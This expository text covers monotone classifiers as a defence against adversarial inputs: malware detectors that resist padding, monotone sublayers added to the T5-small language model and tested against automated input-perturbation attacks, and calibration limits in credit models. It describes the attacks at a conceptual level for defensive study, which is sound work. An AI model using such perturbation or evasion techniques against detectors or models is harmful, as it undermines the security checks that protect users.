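### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Malware writers try to make their programs look harmless to a detector without breaking them, so adding harmless content is often easier than removing something. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) gives two conditions under which a monotone detector makes such padding useless: the attacker can only increase the features that the detector extracts from a file, and the suspicion score never falls when a feature rises. Anything the attacker adds then cannot lower the score, so a flagged file stays flagged.

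The condition on the features is easy to overlook. Adding content to a file can't reduce the number of suspicious instructions, but it can reduce their share. If 10 out of 100 instructions are suspicious, adding 100 harmless ones cuts the share from 10% to 5%. According to the paper, histograms, a common type of feature, are typically not monotone.

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports that only 0.6% of malicious files evaded a network with non-negative weights, but the argument about padding implies that none should have. In training, the network had learned to raise the score slightly for the filler at the end of short files. Longer files contain less filler, so adding content to a file could lower its score even though the network was monotone in its inputs.

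*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* also proves that any detector that resists a given set of changes can be written as a monotone classifier with suitable features. This is easy to see when the only feature is the detector's own verdict, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. If the detector resists the changes, they can't turn a 1 into a 0, so they can't lower this feature. In practice, the hard part is finding features that attackers can't lower and that still separate malicious files from harmless ones.

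Such a detector also can't treat anything an attacker could add as evidence that a file is harmless, which may make false alarms more common. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) starts with a network that fully resists additions, then relaxes the constraint to try to recover accuracy.

The guarantee doesn't cover deletions. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotone classifiers resisted insertions better than other models, but some networks trained to resist both insertions and deletions were more robust to unrestricted changes. More recent research on insertions includes *More Is Never Less* (2026), which uses a monotone form of multiple-instance learning, a method that classifies a whole from its parts.

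### Monotone layers in a language model

Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, applied the constraint to parts of T5-small, a language model with about 60 million parameters. Its layers contain attention, which lets words affect each other's hidden values, and feed-forward sublayers, which process each word's hidden values separately. Cooper and colleagues replaced only the feed-forward sublayers. Each new one computes

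F(h) = h + A⁺g(Ah),

where h contains the hidden values for one word. The fixed matrix A measures h along chosen directions, g is a network with non-negative weights, and A⁺ converts its output back into hidden values. Raising any of the measurements before the sublayer therefore can't lower any of them after it.

The model as a whole is not monotone, because attention and normalisation remain unconstrained. Layer normalisation can reverse a response even when all the weights are positive. Adding a warning or evidence to a prompt can still move the output in any direction.

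Cooper and colleagues tested the model on news summaries, using an automated attack that altered the input text. They counted an attack as successful if it worsened the result by more than 10%. On 100 articles, the attack succeeded 69% of the time against the original pretrained model and 19% against the monotone version. A model with the same kind of additional training but no constraint is a fairer comparison, and its rate was 63%. The average damage fell from 16.2% to 5.2%. Without an attack, the monotone model's summaries were slightly worse, scoring 24.2 against 25.0 for overlap with reference summaries.

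This is a large improvement, but monotonicity may not be the whole cause. The new sublayers differ from the old ones in more than the signs of their weights, and Cooper and colleagues did not test the new design without the sign constraint. The attack also relied on the model's gradients, and they explain the improvement by saying that the constraint can make those gradients smaller. If so, the attack may have missed harmful changes that still exist. Two repeats with other random seeds gave identical results. This suggests that the seed had no effect on the attack, so the repeats add little evidence. A different kind of attack barely affected any of the models.

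The paper also describes the constraint as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Its experiments measure only damage to summaries, so they are not evidence for that claim. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one small model and offer no formal guarantee of robustness.

### Correct signs with poor predictions

A monotone model can get the size of an effect badly wrong outside its training data. Suppose a network learns to predict how many passengers a bus carries, using only days when demand was at most 0.8 busloads. On those days, the number of passengers equals demand, so f(x) = x fits perfectly and is monotone. At a demand of 2, it predicts two busloads of passengers, although the bus holds only one. Another monotone model could fit the same data and stay at 0.8 for any higher demand. Monotonicity requires only that predictions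 not fall as demand rises. In the travel surveys that Feng and colleagues sorted by cost, enforcing the right sign sometimes improved forecasts for expensive trips and sometimes made them much worse.

A monotone network's predicted probabilities can also be badly calibrated, because any increasing transformation of a monotone score is still monotone. For example, squaring the odds turns a 10% risk of default (odds of 1 to 9) into a risk of about 1.2% (odds of 1 to 81). The borrowers keep the same ranking, and each input still moves the predicted risk in the same direction. When the risk depended on the peak, two of Tan's monotone networks had no violations, but their predicted default rates missed the actual ones by an average of 1.1 percentage points for one and 4.2 for the other. Tan also warns that a monotone score can have different error rates for different groups of people.

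Monotonicity can cause some data errors to bias predictions in one direction. If a lender replaces missing exposures with zeros, a monotone model can only lower the predicted risk or leave it the same, so borrowers can benefit from gaps in their records. In Tan's tests, filling a gap of eight consecutive exposures with zeros reduced the AUC by 0.046, while repeating the last known value reduced it by 0.040.

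A response can become flat outside the training range. A decision tree compares each input with thresholds chosen from the training data. If the highest threshold for an exposure is 20, then exposures of 21 and 200 get the same prediction when the other inputs are equal. Adding up many trees doesn't change this. A flat response is still weakly monotone, so it passes every sign test, but it no longer separates high-risk borrowers from even riskier ones.

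Tan tested the models outside the training data by multiplying the test exposures by eight. In two sets of constrained trees with hand-picked features, 24% and 29% of borrowers tied for the highest score, and the AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.790 and 0.784. Trees that received all 24 exposures separately had almost no ties and an AUC of 0.821. Monotone networks with the same hand-picked features did best, with an AUC of 0.848. Many of those features grow in proportion to the exposures, whereas the learned summary, which had an AUC of 0.815, compresses very large values.

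Tan points out that lenders commonly cap inputs at the top of the range used to develop the model and review cases that exceed it. Capping makes any model's response flat above that point, so the differences between these models matter mainly in stress tests, where lenders look at more extreme conditions.
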